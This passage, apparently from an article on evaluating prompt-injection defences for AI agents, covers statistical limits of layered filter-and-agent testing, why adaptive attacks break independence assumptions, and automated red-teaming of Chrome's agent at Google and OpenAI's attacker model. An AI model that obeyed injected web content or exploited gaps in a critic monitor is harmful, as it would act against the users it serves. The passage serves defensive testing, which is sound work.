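Testing the filter first, then running the agent only on the attacks it misses, can reduce the number of agent runs. Suppose the filter misses 5% of attacks and the agent resists all 300 that get past it. The agent's miss rate on attacks that pass the filter is then below about 1%, so both layers fail together on less than about 0.05% of all attacks. Running the agent on every attack would also take 6,000 attacks to show this, but it would need 6,000 agent runs instead of 300.

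These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and represent the attacks the system will face. Running the same 12 injections 100 times each doesn't give 1,200 independent trials, because runs of the same injection are likely to succeed or fail together.

Adaptive attacks violate both assumptions. Each attempt depends on the failures before it, and the attacker moves away from typical injections towards whatever works. If 1,200 revisions of one headphone review all fail, that shows only that this attacker didn't get through on this task in that many attempts. It doesn't mean that the next attempt has less than a 0.25% chance of succeeding.

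A builder can still use the formula if each complete search on a randomly chosen task counts as one trial. If searches on 300 tasks all fail, this attacker, with the same number of attempts per task, would succeed on less than about 1% of similar tasks. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has a better method or makes more attempts. It is therefore sensible to report success rates for several numbers of attempts, as Chen and colleagues do, and to distrust a rate that is still rising when the attempts run out.

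### Automated attack testing at Google and OpenAI

According to Parker, Google's automated systems continuously generate malicious websites in a sandbox and try to divert Chrome's agent from its task. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and language models expand them into many more. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials.

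Engineers can use the attack success rate to see immediately whether a change to the software has made the agent easier to attack. Chrome's automatic updates can then deliver a fix quickly. This covers the last part of the procedure well, but Parker gives no success rates and doesn't say whether Google measures how often the critic fails on attacks that have already succeeded against the planner. When language models derive new attacks from known examples, they may also miss the kinds of attack that those examples leave out.

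OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test its models. This works for finding regressions, but a builder who trains against an automated attacker should test the full stack with a different one.
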